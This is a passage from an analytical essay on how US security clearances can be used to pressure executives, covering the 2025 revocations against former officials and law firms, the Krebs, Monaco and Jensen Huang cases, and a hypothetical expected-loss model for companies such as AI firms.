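Privacy law generally forbids officials to leak the personal information in a clearance file, but knowing that they have read it can still put pressure on a person. An executive who has hidden an affair from a spouse, or an addiction from investors, might hesitate to quarrel with the department that holds the file. This could continue even after the executive gave up the clearance, because the department would still have the file.

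The questionnaire also creates a legal risk. Knowingly lying on it is a federal crime that can bring up to five years in prison, even if the concealed matter was legal. An executive who left out an embarrassing foreign business partner could face prosecution, and might repeat the offence by giving the same answer in the next update. Prosecutors would have to prove that the person lied on purpose, so honest mistakes are much less dangerous. But an investigation alone could make a chief executive's position difficult, which would affect a company with hardly any classified revenue as much as a defence contractor.

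### The stigma of a revocation

Perry Russell-Hunter, who directs the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, told the advisory committee that 98 per cent of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favourably. Outsiders who hear that a chief executive has lost a clearance may therefore assume that the person did something serious, and few will know that the reason may have been an unpaid debt.

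The accusations can also be wrong. Over the past year Russell-Hunter's office reviewed 1,024 statements of reasons and rejected 90 of them, about one in 11, as factually or legally inaccurate. This review is a useful check on the ordinary procedure, but a minister or president who announces a revocation on social media can skip it.

Publicity hurts the company by worrying people who have no connection with classified work. A bank may want to know whether a company it lends to is about to lose its founder, and a foreign customer may wonder whether the accusation involves its own country. Colleagues may suffer more directly. President Trump's 2025 order against the former cybersecurity official Chris Krebs also suspended clearances at his employer, SentinelOne. Even without an announcement, a company's customers for classified work learn that something is wrong from the notices that follow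 an invalidation.

An official who relies on public disgrace to pressure an executive needs the public to believe the accusation. If customers and employees think the revocation was political, they may rally around the executive, and some will see the loss of the clearance as a mark of independence.

### Threats that officials never carry out

Suppose an official mentions to Pruitt over dinner that her clearance is due for another look, and that her newspaper interviews are not helping. She stops giving interviews, and the official does nothing further. The threat has worked without changing her clearance record.

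Pruitt could have doubted that the official would act and still given up the interviews, if she judged that they were worth less to her than the risk. She might have made the same decision without the dinner, after watching another executive lose a clearance for criticising the government. Similarly, several large law firms made deals with the White House in 2025 before any presidential order had named them.

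A successful threat leaves little evidence because officials create most of the documents in a clearance case only when they act on the clearance. They have created none in Pruitt's case, and the official who made the remark can describe it as friendly advice. Pruitt did stop giving interviews, but chief executives do that for many innocent reasons. She is also unlikely to disclose the threat herself, because doing so would bring back the danger she gave in to avoid.

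Counts of revocations are therefore a poor measure of how much pressure officials apply. They include failed threats and punishments meant to warn others, but leave out every executive who complied. However, there would also be no evidence of threats if officials had threatened nobody, so the lack of evidence cannot support a claim that threats are common. Investigators would need evidence such as messages between officials, notes made at the time, or testimony from someone who refused.

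Threats are also limited because a department that forces out the head of an important supplier may disrupt its own projects, and the executive may guess that it won't want to. The more the government relies on a company's models, the less believable the threat becomes. But an official who wants to make an example of someone may accept the disruption, especially if it affects another department.

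### What a threat is worth

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how much a company has at stake:

Expected loss = probability that officials carry out the threat × (monthly profit lost × months of disruption + cost of replacing the leader)

Companies publish only some of the information needed to estimate how much pressure a leader's clearance puts on them. Washington Technology's article on the SpaceX filing puts government work, both classified and unclassified, at about a fifth of the company's revenue, a share that would be higher without xAI and the social network X. The cost of replacing Musk is harder to estimate. SpaceX has told investors that losing him "could significantly disrupt our management structure", and it carries no insurance against losing him, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026). Such insurance normally pays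 out for death or disability, so it would probably not cover a lost clearance anyway.

The three companies below are hypothetical. Each makes a profit of $100 million a month, would spend $300 million to replace its leader, and estimates a 10 per cent chance that officials will act. Profit is spread evenly across the business.

Ashdown and Brightwater both have classified contracts with two years left to run. These contracts make up 1 per cent of Ashdown's business, and if its leader lost the clearance, Ashdown would keep the leader and give up the contracts. They make up 40 per cent of Brightwater's business, and giving them up would cost $960 million. In the same situation, Brightwater would therefore replace its leader with a cleared deputy and accept about three months of disruption.

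Calder has no classified contracts, but an imagined law requires its leader to hold a clearance. Nobody else at the company has one, so a successor would have to wait about eight months, the typical time for a first Top Secret clearance. Stalled decisions would cost $30 million a month during the wait.

| Hypothetical figures | Ashdown | Brightwater | Calder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified share of business | 1% | 40% | None |
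| Monthly profit lost | $1 million | $40 million | $30 million |
| Months of disruption | 24 | 3 | 8 |
| Cost of replacing the leader | $0 | $300 million | $300 million |
| Loss if officials act | $24 million | $420 million | $540 million |
| Expected loss at 10% | $2.4 million | $42 million | $54 million |

Now suppose officials want each company to drop a policy, and dropping it would cost the company $10 million. Ashdown should refuse unless it thinks the chance that officials will act is above about 42 per cent ($10 million divided by $24 million). The threshold is only 2.4 per cent for Brightwater and 1.9 per cent for Calder, so a vague remark might be enough to make either of them give in.

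Calder's result depends heavily on the guess that it would lose $30 million a month. If the law also forbade it to operate without a cleared leader, it would lose the full $100 million a month, and its expected loss would rise to $110 million. If the law let an uncleared deputy take over at once, the expected loss could fall to little more than $30 million, a tenth of the replacement cost. Even then, Calder, which has no secrets to protect, would have a far larger expected loss than Ashdown.

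Most importantly, the formula omits that the threat is usually made to the leader, whose interests differ from the company's. Brightwater would lose least by dismissing its chief executive, who would then lose a job, a reputation and perhaps a fortune in unvested shares. The chief executive may therefore give in to a demand that the board, looking only at the company's losses, would have told them to resist. Ashdown's leader has a safer job, but the vetting file could still hold something that leader wants to protect.

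The calculation also leaves out unclassified customers who are scared off, staff who resign because the company gave in, and the chance of winning in court. The 10 per cent figure is artificial because officials are more likely to threaten companies they expect to yield. The calculation also covers only one demand, and a concession may not end the matter. If Brightwater drops its policy over $10 million, the officials have learned that it gives in to pressure, and they still control its leader's clearance.

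## The 2025 revocations against former officials and law firms

Between January and August 2025, President Trump and his Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, publicly ordered agencies to revoke the clearances of about 100 named people and to suspend those of everyone working at several law firms. Most of those named were former officials, not executives. But the law firms were private businesses, and Trump combined their clearance suspensions with penalties that a government could also use against an AI company.

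### Precedents before 2025

American officials had removed a prominent critic's clearance long before Trump. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear weapons programme, revoked the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb. He had advised against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, and officials also cited his past links to communists. The commission ruled against him after a long hearing with lawyers and witnesses. In 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the decision because the commission had broken its own rules.

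In July 2018 Trump's press secretary, Sarah Sanders, said that the White House was considering removing the clearances of six former officials, whom she accused of having "politicized" and "monetized" their public service. The threat was partly empty, since two of the six, the former FBI leaders James Comey and Andrew McCabe, no longer had clearances (Fleishman, 2018, *Trump Threatens to Revoke Security Clearances of Critics from Past Administrations*). Michael Hayden, who had run both the CIA and the NSA, said that he didn't go back for classified briefings and that losing his clearance would not affect what he said or wrote.

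The next month the White House announced that Trump had revoked the clearance of another of the six, former CIA director John Brennan. Trump ordered Brennan's clearance revoked again in 2025, so officials may never have completed the first revocation.

Former presidents receive intelligence briefings as a courtesy from their successors, not because they hold a clearance. Joe Biden denied Donald Trump these briefings in 2021, and Trump ended Biden's in 2025. AP's *A look at those Trump has targeted* (2025) described Trump's decision as payback. Biden's decision is a precedent for keeping secrets from a political rival, but Trump did not lose a job or a customer because of it.

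### The laptop letter

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump signed *Holding Former Government Officials Accountable for Election Interference* (White House, 2025). The order directed the Director of National Intelligence to revoke "any current or active clearances" held by John Bolton, a former national security adviser, and 49 former intelligence officials who had signed a letter shortly before the 2020 election.

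The letter concerned emails from a laptop Biden's son Hunter left at a repair shop. The signatories wrote that the appearance of the emails had "all the classic earmarks of a Russian information operation", but said they did not know whether the emails were genuine. In his order, Trump accused them of coordinating with the Biden campaign and using the intelligence agencies' prestige to manipulate the election. He did not accuse them of revealing secrets, and they had sent the letter to the CIA's prepublication review board before releasing it. He did, however, accuse Bolton of filling a memoir with sensitive information for money.

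Trump judged the 49 signatories as a group, without discussing what any one of them had done. He revoked their clearances first and gave the Director of National Intelligence 90 days to report afterward on any further misconduct connected with the letter and on who else deserved discipline.

Several signatories held clearances in 2020, according to the order, but it doesn't indicate how many still did in 2025. The administration doesn't seem to have been careful about this. ODNI's press release *First 100 Days* (2025) lists "the 51 signers" among the people whose clearances Gabbard had revoked, although Trump's order had noted that two of them were dead.

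### The March memorandum

Two months later, *Rescinding Security Clearances and Access to Classified Information from Specified Individuals* (Trump, 2025) named 15 people and "any other member" of Biden's family. The list included Biden, Kamala Harris, Hillary Clinton, two Republican former members of Congress who had opposed Trump, and Lisa Monaco, a former deputy attorney general who later joined Microsoft. It also included Alvin Bragg, the Manhattan district attorney, whose office had prosecuted Trump.

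Trump gave the same reason for everyone, that their access to classified information was "no longer in the national interest". He did not allege any particular conduct, and he again ordered agencies to revoke "any active" clearances without indicating who had one. A local prosecutor like Bragg would seldom need a clearance.

The memorandum also ended the 15 people's unescorted access to secure government buildings and required agencies to inform private employers if any of them held a clearance through their job. An executive on such a list could therefore expect the government to contact the company.

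Mark Zaid, a Washington lawyer who represents whistleblowers and intelligence officers, had more to lose than most of the others because he cannot advise many of his clients without reading classified documents. He had held a clearance for over two decades. One of his clients made the complaint that led to Trump's first impeachment, and Trump later called Zaid a "sleazeball" and suggested suing him, "maybe for treason".

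In February 2025 Zaid sued the government on behalf of FBI employees who had investigated the attack on the Capitol. Four days later a news outlet reported that Trump planned to revoke his clearance. Gabbard announced the revocation on social media in March, before Trump issued the memorandum, and the agencies later sent letters. Zaid then lost access even to classified documents he had filed for current clients.

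The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) describes this sequence and records the government's admission that Zaid received none of the usual process. In December 2025, he won a temporary order restoring his clearance, and the government appealed.

### The orders against law firms

Trump's first action against a law firm was harsh, but its clearance suspensions were fairly narrow, applying only to people who had done the work he objected to. In a memorandum of 25 February 2025, he told agencies to suspend the clearances of Peter Koski, a lawyer at Covington & Burling, and of everyone else at the firm who had helped Jack Smith, the special counsel who brought two criminal cases against Trump. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) described this memorandum in its later ruling on the firm WilmerHale. Trump also ordered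 a review of Covington's government contracts.

Between 6 March and 9 April, Trump then issued orders covering whole firms: Perkins Coie, Paul Weiss, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey. The four orders that ended up in court made different accusations, but the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for Appellants* (2026), which defends them, describes their substance as identical.

Trump accused Perkins Coie of hiring the research company behind a false dossier about him during the 2016 election, and of working with donors to overturn election laws. He objected to Jenner and WilmerHale partly because they had employed lawyers from Robert Mueller's investigation of his 2016 campaign. He accused Susman of helping to "degrade the quality of American elections". The government did not dispute that this referred to the firm's work for state election officials and for Dominion Voting Systems,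 the voting machine maker he had wrongly blamed for his 2020 defeat. He also accused all four firms of racial discrimination against their staff or applicants.

| Penalty | What the orders required | Does it depend on a clearance? |
|---|---|---|
| Clearances | Immediate suspension for everyone at the firm, pending a review | Yes |
| Government services | No more use of secure rooms or other government property and services | Partly |
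| Contracts | An end, where the law allowed, to contracts for which the firm had been hired | No |
| Disclosure by clients | Government contractors to reveal any business they did with the firm | No |
| Buildings and meetings | Limits on entering federal buildings and on dealing with officials | No |
| Government jobs | No hiring of the firm's staff without a waiver | No |
| Discrimination inquiries | Federal reviews of employment practices at large law firms | No |

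The administration suspended the clearances of the firms' staff without assessing them individually. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) on the Susman order, it neither contacted the firm beforehand nor gave it a chance to reply. The orders provided for a review of whether the clearances were "consistent with the national interest" without specifying a deadline or what the review would involve. They also suspended clearances instead of revoking them, which can leave holders with nothing to appeal.

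The total number of clearances affected is unknown. Susman alone has more than 230 lawyers, but most trial lawyers never need to see classified information. Some of the clearances had nothing to do with the firms' work, including one that a Susman lawyer held for military service.

Paul Clement, who represented the four firms on appeal, described a Perkins Coie lawyer who had received a clearance on 12 February 2025 after an exhaustive individual assessment. Trump suspended it 22 days later, along with the clearances of everyone else at the firm. The Texas Lawbook, a legal news site, reports that Clement also mentioned lawyers who were about to serve as reserve officers. The technology executives whom the Army commissioned in 2025 and 2026 could likewise lose a military clearance because of a quarrel between the president and their employer.

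### Nine firms settle and four sue

Paul Weiss made a deal within days, promising millions of dollars' worth of free legal work, and Trump withdrew the order against it. Eight other firms then made deals to avoid similar orders: A&O Shearman, Cadwalader, Kirkland & Ellis, Latham & Watkins, Milbank, Simpson Thacher, Skadden and Willkie Farr.

The nine firms pledged $940 million in free legal services, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Targeted Law Firms Fight DOJ Bid to Revive Orders* (2026). The services were to go to causes the firms shared with the White House. Best Law Firms' *Trump Administration Hopes to Revive Executive Orders Targeting Law Firms* adds that the firms agreed to change or drop diversity programmes and to hire lawyers from across the political spectrum. None of these terms concerns the handling of classified information.

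Perkins Coie, Jenner, WilmerHale and Susman sued instead, and each won a permanent injunction against the order it faced. They kept their clearances and promised the White House nothing, but they had to fight the government in public without knowing how their clients would react. The government appealed. In March 2026 the Justice Department told the appeals court it was dropping the case, then reversed that decision less than 24 hours later. Covington did not sue, and it does not appear among the nine firms that settled.

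On 12 March, a judge blocked the contracting, hiring and building-access restrictions on Perkins Coie, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice*. All eight firms that followed Paul Weiss made their deals after that ruling. Their lawyers could see that they had a good chance of winning in court, so the firms probably feared something a victory would not prevent, such as nervous clients quickly moving to other firms and not coming back.

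### How much of the pressure came from clearances

The four firms that sued moved much faster to stop the other penalties than to recover their clearances. In the table below, day counts start when each order was signed.

| Firm | Order signed | Days until a judge blocked the contract and building penalties | Days until a judge blocked the clearance suspensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perkins Coie | 6 March 2025 | 6 | 57 |
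| Jenner & Block | 25 March 2025 | 3 | 59 |
| WilmerHale | 27 March 2025 | 1 | 61 |
| Susman Godfrey | 9 April 2025 | 6 | 79 |

Perkins Coie, Jenner and Susman did not include the clearance suspensions in their requests for emergency relief. WilmerHale asked the judge to block the whole order against it but at first got relief only from the sections on contracts and building access. The firms could evidently survive two months without the clearances. They may also have left the suspensions out for tactical reasons, since judges are reluctant to interfere with decisions about classified information and a weak claim could have slowed the stronger ones.

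The other penalties were so urgent for Susman because about a third of its active cases are before federal courts and agencies, and nearly 20 of its clients do business with the government or have affiliates that hold government contracts. Under the order, those contractors would have had to disclose that they used Susman even if the firm's work had nothing to do with the contract. If the work was related, they would have risked losing the contract. Clients soon asked how the order would affect the firm's ability to represent them.

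The Justice Department points out that agencies never carried out the orders' sections on contracts and building access. This is weak evidence that those sections were harmless, because judges blocked them within a week. The threat of an order was also effective, since eight firms that had not received one settled and pledged most of the $940 million.

Clearances were probably a small part of the pressure on a large law firm, but they were nearly all of the pressure on Zaid, because his practice depends on classified work. The difference resembles the one between the hypothetical companies Ashdown, which could give up its classified contracts, and Brightwater, which could not. Most AI companies sell far more to private business than to intelligence agencies, so a rule that made government contractors disclose their use of a company's models would probably put more pressure on the company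 than the loss of its chief executive's clearance.

Clearance suspensions may still appeal to an official because, although mild, they are harder to overturn than severe penalties, which a judge can block the next day. After the appeals court heard the law firm cases in May 2026, James Pearce, a lawyer at the Washington Litigation Group, said reviving the clearance section was one of the government's best chances of a partial win, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders*.

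### The August list

On 19 August 2025 Gabbard announced that she had revoked the clearances of 37 current and former officials. Her memorandum gave four grounds: politicising or weaponising intelligence, failing to protect classified information, failing to follow professional standards of analysis, and other conduct "detrimental to the trust and confidence" that access requires. She alleged that each person had done some or all of these things, but did not say who had done which. The television station KVIA reported that the memorandum cited no specific evidence.

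Many of the 37 had left government years earlier, and the number who still held clearances is unknown. According to AP's *Trump administration revokes security clearances of 37 current and former government officials* (2025), many found out from the news, as Hannah did. Joel Willett, a former CIA officer who had left government 10 years earlier, told AP that nobody had given him a reason. For people like him, the loss may have been mostly symbolic, although losing a clearance reduces a former official's chances of consulting work.

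The effects were much more serious for those still in government. House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2025) wrote to Gabbard that one of the 37 was leading the NSA's work on artificial intelligence and that another was reportedly an undercover CIA officer. At least two more worked for Congress, which oversees the executive branch that revoked their clearances. The intelligence officers were likely to lose their posts, and publishing an undercover officer's name may permanently end that officer's career. The NSA also tests advanced AI models, so the loss of an experienced specialist there affects AI companies too.

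The committee's Democrats asked Gabbard what evidence she had against each person, who had gathered it, whether she had consulted the agencies' own security officials, and whether anyone had received notice or a chance to appeal. They pointed out that real misconduct by 37 people, some of them senior officers, would mean there were serious problems in how agencies grant clearances. The Democrats are Gabbard's political opponents, but an ordinary revocation file would contain the answers to all these questions.

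### The administration's case

Trump complained that the former intelligence officials who signed the laptop letter had exploited their old positions. Voters could not check what the signatories knew, and some would naturally assume that 51 intelligence veterans had seen secret information. John Ratcliffe, then Director of National Intelligence, said no intelligence supported the idea of Russian involvement.

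A president could reasonably want people with access to secrets not to use that status in a campaign, and the January order makes this official policy. But the 13 guidelines for judging clearance holders contain no such explicit rule. Trump punished the signatories under a policy he announced the same day, more than four years after they signed the letter.

The allegations of leaking fit the guidelines much better. Trump accused Bolton of leaking, and *Gabbard Pulls Security Clearance of 37 Intelligence Professionals* (Allen, 2025) reports that Gabbard accused some of the 37 of it. But she joined her accusations with "and/or", so any particular person on the list may have leaked nothing. She also argued that a clearance is "a privilege, not a right". That is correct, but clearance holders are still ordinarily entitled to reasons and a chance to reply.

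The administration based its case against the law firms on conduct that it considers outside the protection of free speech. In the Perkins Coie order, Trump argued that people who openly discriminate by race or sex show too little respect for equality to be trusted with the nation's secrets. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Law Firm Targeting Over Security Queried by Judges* reports that Abhishek Kambli, the Justice Department's lawyer, told the appeals court that the Constitution does not protect a firm's decision to hire lawyers who, in the president's view, had behaved improperly. The government can investigate illegal discrimination, but a firm's hiring policy reveals very little about whether a junior lawyer with a reserve commission will protect classified information.

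The administration's broadest argument is that the president controls access to secrets and does not have to justify clearance decisions to a judge. A clearance decision is a prediction about how someone will behave, and the Justice Department argues that courts lack both the expertise and the authority to second-guess it. According to Law360's *Perkins Coie LLP v. DOJ, et al* (2026), the administration's position, as Kambli argued it in May 2026, was that courts could not review a revocation even if the president had made it because of someone's race or religion, or because the person had refused to pay a $1 million bribe. Because this argument would apply equally to good and bad reasons, it does not help show that the 2025 reasons were good.

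### Evidence of punishment for speech and advocacy

Much of the evidence of retaliation comes from Trump's own orders, in which he cited the firms' clients, lawsuits and donations as grounds for the penalties. The government suggested in court that one accusation against Susman referred to a donation to a gay-rights legal group that had sued over a military policy. Lawyers are supposed to be free to take unpopular cases, and doing so does not suggest they would leak secrets. After winning the 2024 election, Trump also said there were many law firms "that we're going to be going after".

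The deal with Paul Weiss is especially hard to explain as a security measure. If the firm's staff had been a danger to classified information, a promise of free legal work would not have changed that. The administration could reply that it had several aims and that the firm had satisfied it on discrimination. That would explain why it ended the employment inquiry, but not why it had brought the clearances into the dispute.

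In Zaid's case, the evidence includes years of personal attacks by the president and a report of the planned revocation within days of a lawsuit. Gabbard later agreed in an interview that the recent revocations had been "fun". The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted that the government did not meaningfully rebut the claim that it had denied him the usual process because of his legal work. If the government had a security concern about him, it would have had good reason to mention it.

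The evidence about the August list is more mixed. Some of the 37 officials on it had signed a 2019 letter supporting the impeachment inquiry into Trump. Axios' *Trump administration revokes security clearances of 37 U.S. officials* (2025) reports that Laura Loomer, an activist close to Trump, publicised the letter a month before the revocations and noted that some signatories still had clearances. The timing is suspicious, particularly for someone like Willett, who had done no intelligence work for a decade.

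Others on the list had worked on the assessment that Russia interfered in the 2016 election. Gabbard believes officials distorted that assessment, so she could have chosen those people for their work rather than their opinions. Warner (2025), in *Statement of Senate Intel Vice Chairman On Director Gabbard’s Abuse and Politicization*, called the list "seemingly random", which fits neither explanation very well.

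Some of the 37 may have leaked or distorted intelligence. A written statement of reasons for each person would have let at least the accused, and perhaps the congressional committees, tell which ones had. It would also have helped Gabbard if her accusations were sound.

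## Technology executives whose clearances became a political issue

Most of the people on the 2025 lists had left government for good, and few had a large employer that officials could pressure. Chris Krebs and Lisa Monaco were exceptions. Trump acted against both because of their earlier public service, and his actions also involved their employers, SentinelOne and Microsoft. By contrast, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, is close to the president and lost his clearance during a scandal that would have alarmed any security officer.

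### Chris Krebs and SentinelOne

During the 2020 election, Krebs ran the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American elections from hackers. His staff published a website that rebutted rumours of fraud, many of which Trump was spreading. Trump fired him by tweet two weeks after the vote. By April 2025 Krebs was in charge of public policy at SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company that sells AI-based tools for detecting attacks.

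On 9 April 2025, the day he signed the order against Susman Godfrey, Trump also signed a memorandum revoking any clearance Krebs still held. It suspended the clearances of everyone at SentinelOne, pending a review of whether they were "consistent with the national interest". Zero Day's *Trump Signs Memorandum Revoking Security Clearance of Former CISA Director Chris Krebs* (2025) reports that Krebs did not answer when asked whether he had an active clearance. A former homeland security official quoted in CyberScoop's *Trump signs order stripping Chris Krebs of security clearance* said the suspension covered people at "entities associated with Krebs". Officials could have stretched that phrase to cover a university or a charity.

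Trump's stated reasons were mostly about speech. He accused Krebs of suppressing conservative opinions, wrongly denying that the election was rigged, and skewing public debate about COVID-19. He also ordered a review of six years of CISA's work, partly to determine whether Krebs had spread classified information without permission. Doing so would be a proper ground for revoking a clearance, but Trump revoked Krebs's before the review had examined the question. The only security reason he gave for suspending the clearances of Krebs's colleagues was that they worked with him.

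SentinelOne replied that fewer than 10 of its employees held clearances, that it would cooperate with any review, and that it expected no material effect on its business. It called the White House "a crucial collaborator" and said the memorandum concerned Krebs's previous government job, but did not defend him. The company had much to lose besides the clearances. In 2024 it had joined a CISA programme for monitoring federal networks and won approval to handle sensitive government data. Officials who wanted to hurt SentinelOne could have bought less from it without touching anyone's clearance.

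Krebs resigned a week after the memorandum. He told colleagues by email that he needed to take on the fight outside the company and give it his full attention. The Department of Homeland Security later removed him from Global Entry, a programme that speeds approved travellers through border checks, and told CNN that he was under investigation. The administration does not seem to have published the results of its review of Krebs or of the SentinelOne clearances, or said whether the employees got theirs back. SentinelOne's revenue kept growing through 2025, so its forecast about the business was probably right.

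Judging by the example of the hypothetical company Ashdown, SentinelOne should have been nearly immune to this kind of pressure, because it had so few cleared staff that it could have done without them. Yet Krebs resigned within seven days. He faced a federal investigation, which partly explains his departure and is reason enough to leave a demanding job. He also said the resignation was his own decision, and no public evidence shows that the company asked for it. The case therefore shows how the whole memorandum affected an executive, and clearances were only one part of that memorandum.

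Suspending the clearances of Krebs's colleagues probably mattered more than the small number of people affected would suggest. If Trump had revoked only Krebs's clearance, Krebs could have stayed in his job without harming anyone else. Once colleagues had lost access because they worked with him, staying meant asking them to accept that loss. An executive with a conscience may find this pressure harder to resist than a threat to his own career.

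### Lisa Monaco and Microsoft

Monaco, who was deputy attorney general under Biden, joined Microsoft in 2025 as president of global affairs. Trump had already revoked her clearance in the March memorandum. On 26 September he demanded in a social media post that Microsoft fire her immediately. In August he had demanded that Intel's chief executive resign.

Trump called Monaco a menace to national security and pointed to Microsoft's large government contracts. As support, he cited the government's decisions to strip her of her clearances, cut off her access to intelligence and ban her from federal property. The argument is circular because he had alleged no particular misconduct by her in March, yet in September he treated the revocation as confirming wrongful acts, without describing any mishandling of secrets. Someone unfamiliar with the case could easily have thought the revocation resulted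 from an investigation.

He also objected that her new job would give her access to highly sensitive information. The revocation already barred Microsoft from showing her classified information, if that is what he meant, and a clearance does not affect who may see Microsoft's own plans and products. The job may not have required a clearance either, since Microsoft's board could probably have passed a resolution excluding someone in her post from access to classified information.

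Microsoft declined to comment. No dismissal seems to have followed, and the government does not appear to have cancelled any contracts in response. Trump had issued no order and set no deadline, so there was nothing for the company to obey or challenge in court. Microsoft was also in a good position to wait, because federal agencies run on its software and removing it would have caused more trouble for the government than for the company.

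Keeping Monaco did have a drawback for Microsoft, because her job includes dealing with governments and the March memorandum had ended her unescorted access to secure federal buildings. Her case may also have affected hiring at other companies. A board choosing between two equally able former officials could prefer the one the president had not attacked, and nobody outside the boardroom would know. Microsoft's silence is good evidence that a very large supplier can ignore a demand of this kind, but smaller firms have less reason to feel safe.

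### Jensen Huang and Nvidia

Nvidia designs the chips on which most AI companies train their models and helps build supercomputers for the Energy Department's laboratories. Its co-founder, Jensen Huang, received a Q clearance in 2019 for the company's work with Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. Inquisitr's *Wright says Jensen Huang 'quite unlikely' to get clearance back* (2026) reports that two officials described it to the New York Times as a "limited-use" clearance. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, said it covered only what Huang needed to know to design the department's computing systems.

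In late 2023 Huang met Alice Huang, a Chinese citizen and a top executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips and rented out access to them. They began an affair in 2024. In late October 2026 the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials suspected her of working for China.

Nvidia at first stood by its chief executive and said it had no national security concerns (Gooding, 2026, *What Jensen Huang told Nvidia event after 12-hour testimony to congress*). Reports of other affairs followed within days. On 8 November the board ordered an outside investigation into whether the relationship with Alice Huang had led to breaches of the law or company policy, and on 12 November Huang resigned.

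Jensen Huang returned to Nvidia on 23 November. Trump had urged the company to reinstate him and has acknowledged that a falling stock market was one of his reasons. Attorney General Todd Blanche had given assurances that no investigation of Huang was under way. That day Trump said the government had "no reason to believe" Huang's return posed a security risk, according to CBS News' *Trump says "no reason to believe" Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia* (2026). Blanche did not say whether investigators had interviewed Huang or looked into the relationship, so it is unclear how much the government had checked before Trump made his statement.

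### Whether officials revoked the clearance or let it end

Journalists and officials have given conflicting accounts of what happened to Huang's clearance. CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang still has security clearance, sources say* (2026) and its *Jensen Huang said he wasn't sure if he still has security clearance* (2026), published ten days later, gave opposite answers about whether he still had it. CNN first identified the clearance as a Q, and writers have interpreted its report differently. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Jensen Huang Reportedly Had a Q-Level Nuclear Security Clearance*, understood CNN to mean that officials had recently revoked the clearance, while Taylor (2026), in *I criticized Trump and lost my clearance*, took it to mean only that the clearance was no longer active.

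| Date in 2026 | Source | Account of the clearance |
|---|---|---|
| 24 November | CBS News | Huang still holds it |
| 3 December | CNN | Revoked recently, or no longer active |
| 4 December | CBS News | It ended when he resigned, and nobody has restored it |
| 4 December | Energy officials, to the New York Times | Revoked in the days after he resigned |
| 4 December | Wright, on NBC | Revoked when he left Nvidia |

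The November report conflicts with the three accounts of 4 December. If the clearance ended soon after 12 November, the people who spoke to CBS on the 24th were mistaken or had old information. This is plausible because a database can still list a clearance as active after another office has ended it. The department may instead have cancelled the clearance after the criticism grew and then falsely given the earlier date. It could settle the matter by publishing the dated notice.

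The word "revoked" is probably misleading. A contested revocation at the Energy Department can take most of a year, and Huang's clearance was gone in days or weeks. A suspension can be that fast, but it comes with written reasons, and nobody has reported such a notice. On 1 December Huang told two House committees that he didn't recall whether he had an active clearance. This is only weak evidence that he had received no notice, because he said "I do not recall" 138 times in the same interview.

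Wright's explanation also implies that the department made no finding against Huang. Wright told NBC that the clearance was "not necessarily" for Huang "as a human" but "for Jensen as the leader of Nvidia." This is literally wrong, because officials investigate and clear a person, and the next chief executive could not have inherited Huang's clearance. But it fairly describes sponsorship, which would have ended with Huang's job.

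Huang's return makes the explanation harder to accept as complete. If the department ended his clearance only because he had left the post, his reinstatement 11 days later should have revived the case for restoring it. Wright said that nobody had asked, but a request would need a government sponsor, most likely the department itself. Asked about Huang's chances, Wright said that not all the facts were known but that a new clearance was "quite unlikely". The clearance may well have ended for an administrative reason and not been restored for a security reason. Huang now has something close to a refusal, which a cabinet member announced on television, but no decision that he could appeal.

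Newspapers reported little of this. Free Press Journal's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Top-Level US Security Clearance* (2026) linked the revocation of Huang's clearance to scrutiny of his ties to China. The summary above Hallas's *Wright says Jensen Huang had his security clearance revoked* (2026) said the clearance gave access to "nuclear codes", but a Q clearance limited to computer design does not give that access.

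### The security case against Huang

Officials had the material for a formal case, even if they never made one. Under Guideline B, which covers foreign influence, a secret relationship with a foreign citizen raises concerns that the other person may be working for an intelligence service and that the service may use the secret as blackmail. Alice Huang also had a commercial interest in his decisions, since her company was buying billions of dollars' worth of his chips.

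There is some evidence that the relationship affected Nvidia's conduct. Tim Teter, the company's general counsel, told House investigators that one "must consider the possibility" that Huang wanted him to approach the government about Megaspeed as a favour to Alice Huang. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026) adds that Teter believed Huang had withheld information from him. Teter's testimony is far from proof of that motive, but doubts count against the holder in a clearance case.

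The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) reports that at least once, in China, Alice Huang had unmonitored access to a phone and a computer on which Jensen Huang kept confidential Nvidia business information. That is worrying for Nvidia whether or not she was a spy, but it does not show that she saw classified information, which he could not lawfully have kept on those devices. Wright, who has a stake in the matter because his department issued the clearance, thought it "extremely unlikely" that sensitive information from the department's work with Nvidia had leaked, but admitted he could not be certain.

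Huang's failure to report the relationship may be the most serious issue. He told the House committees that he did not recall whether he had reported it. Two days later, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he had not reported it and that his lawyers had said he did not need to.

Taylor, a former homeland security official who filled in the same questionnaire himself, argues that the lawyers were wrong. Applicants must state on the form whether they have had close or continuing contact in the past seven years with any foreign citizen to whom they are bound by affection, influence, common interests or obligation. Clearance holders are normally reinvestigated every five years, and Huang's reinvestigation would have been due in 2024. If he completed the form before the affair began, he might have answered truthfully, although a customer of that size arguably counts as a common interest.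 But holders must also report an intimate relationship when it develops. Taylor adds that, by Huang's own account, he took the legal advice recently, after the newspaper reports, so it cannot explain why he had kept quiet before.

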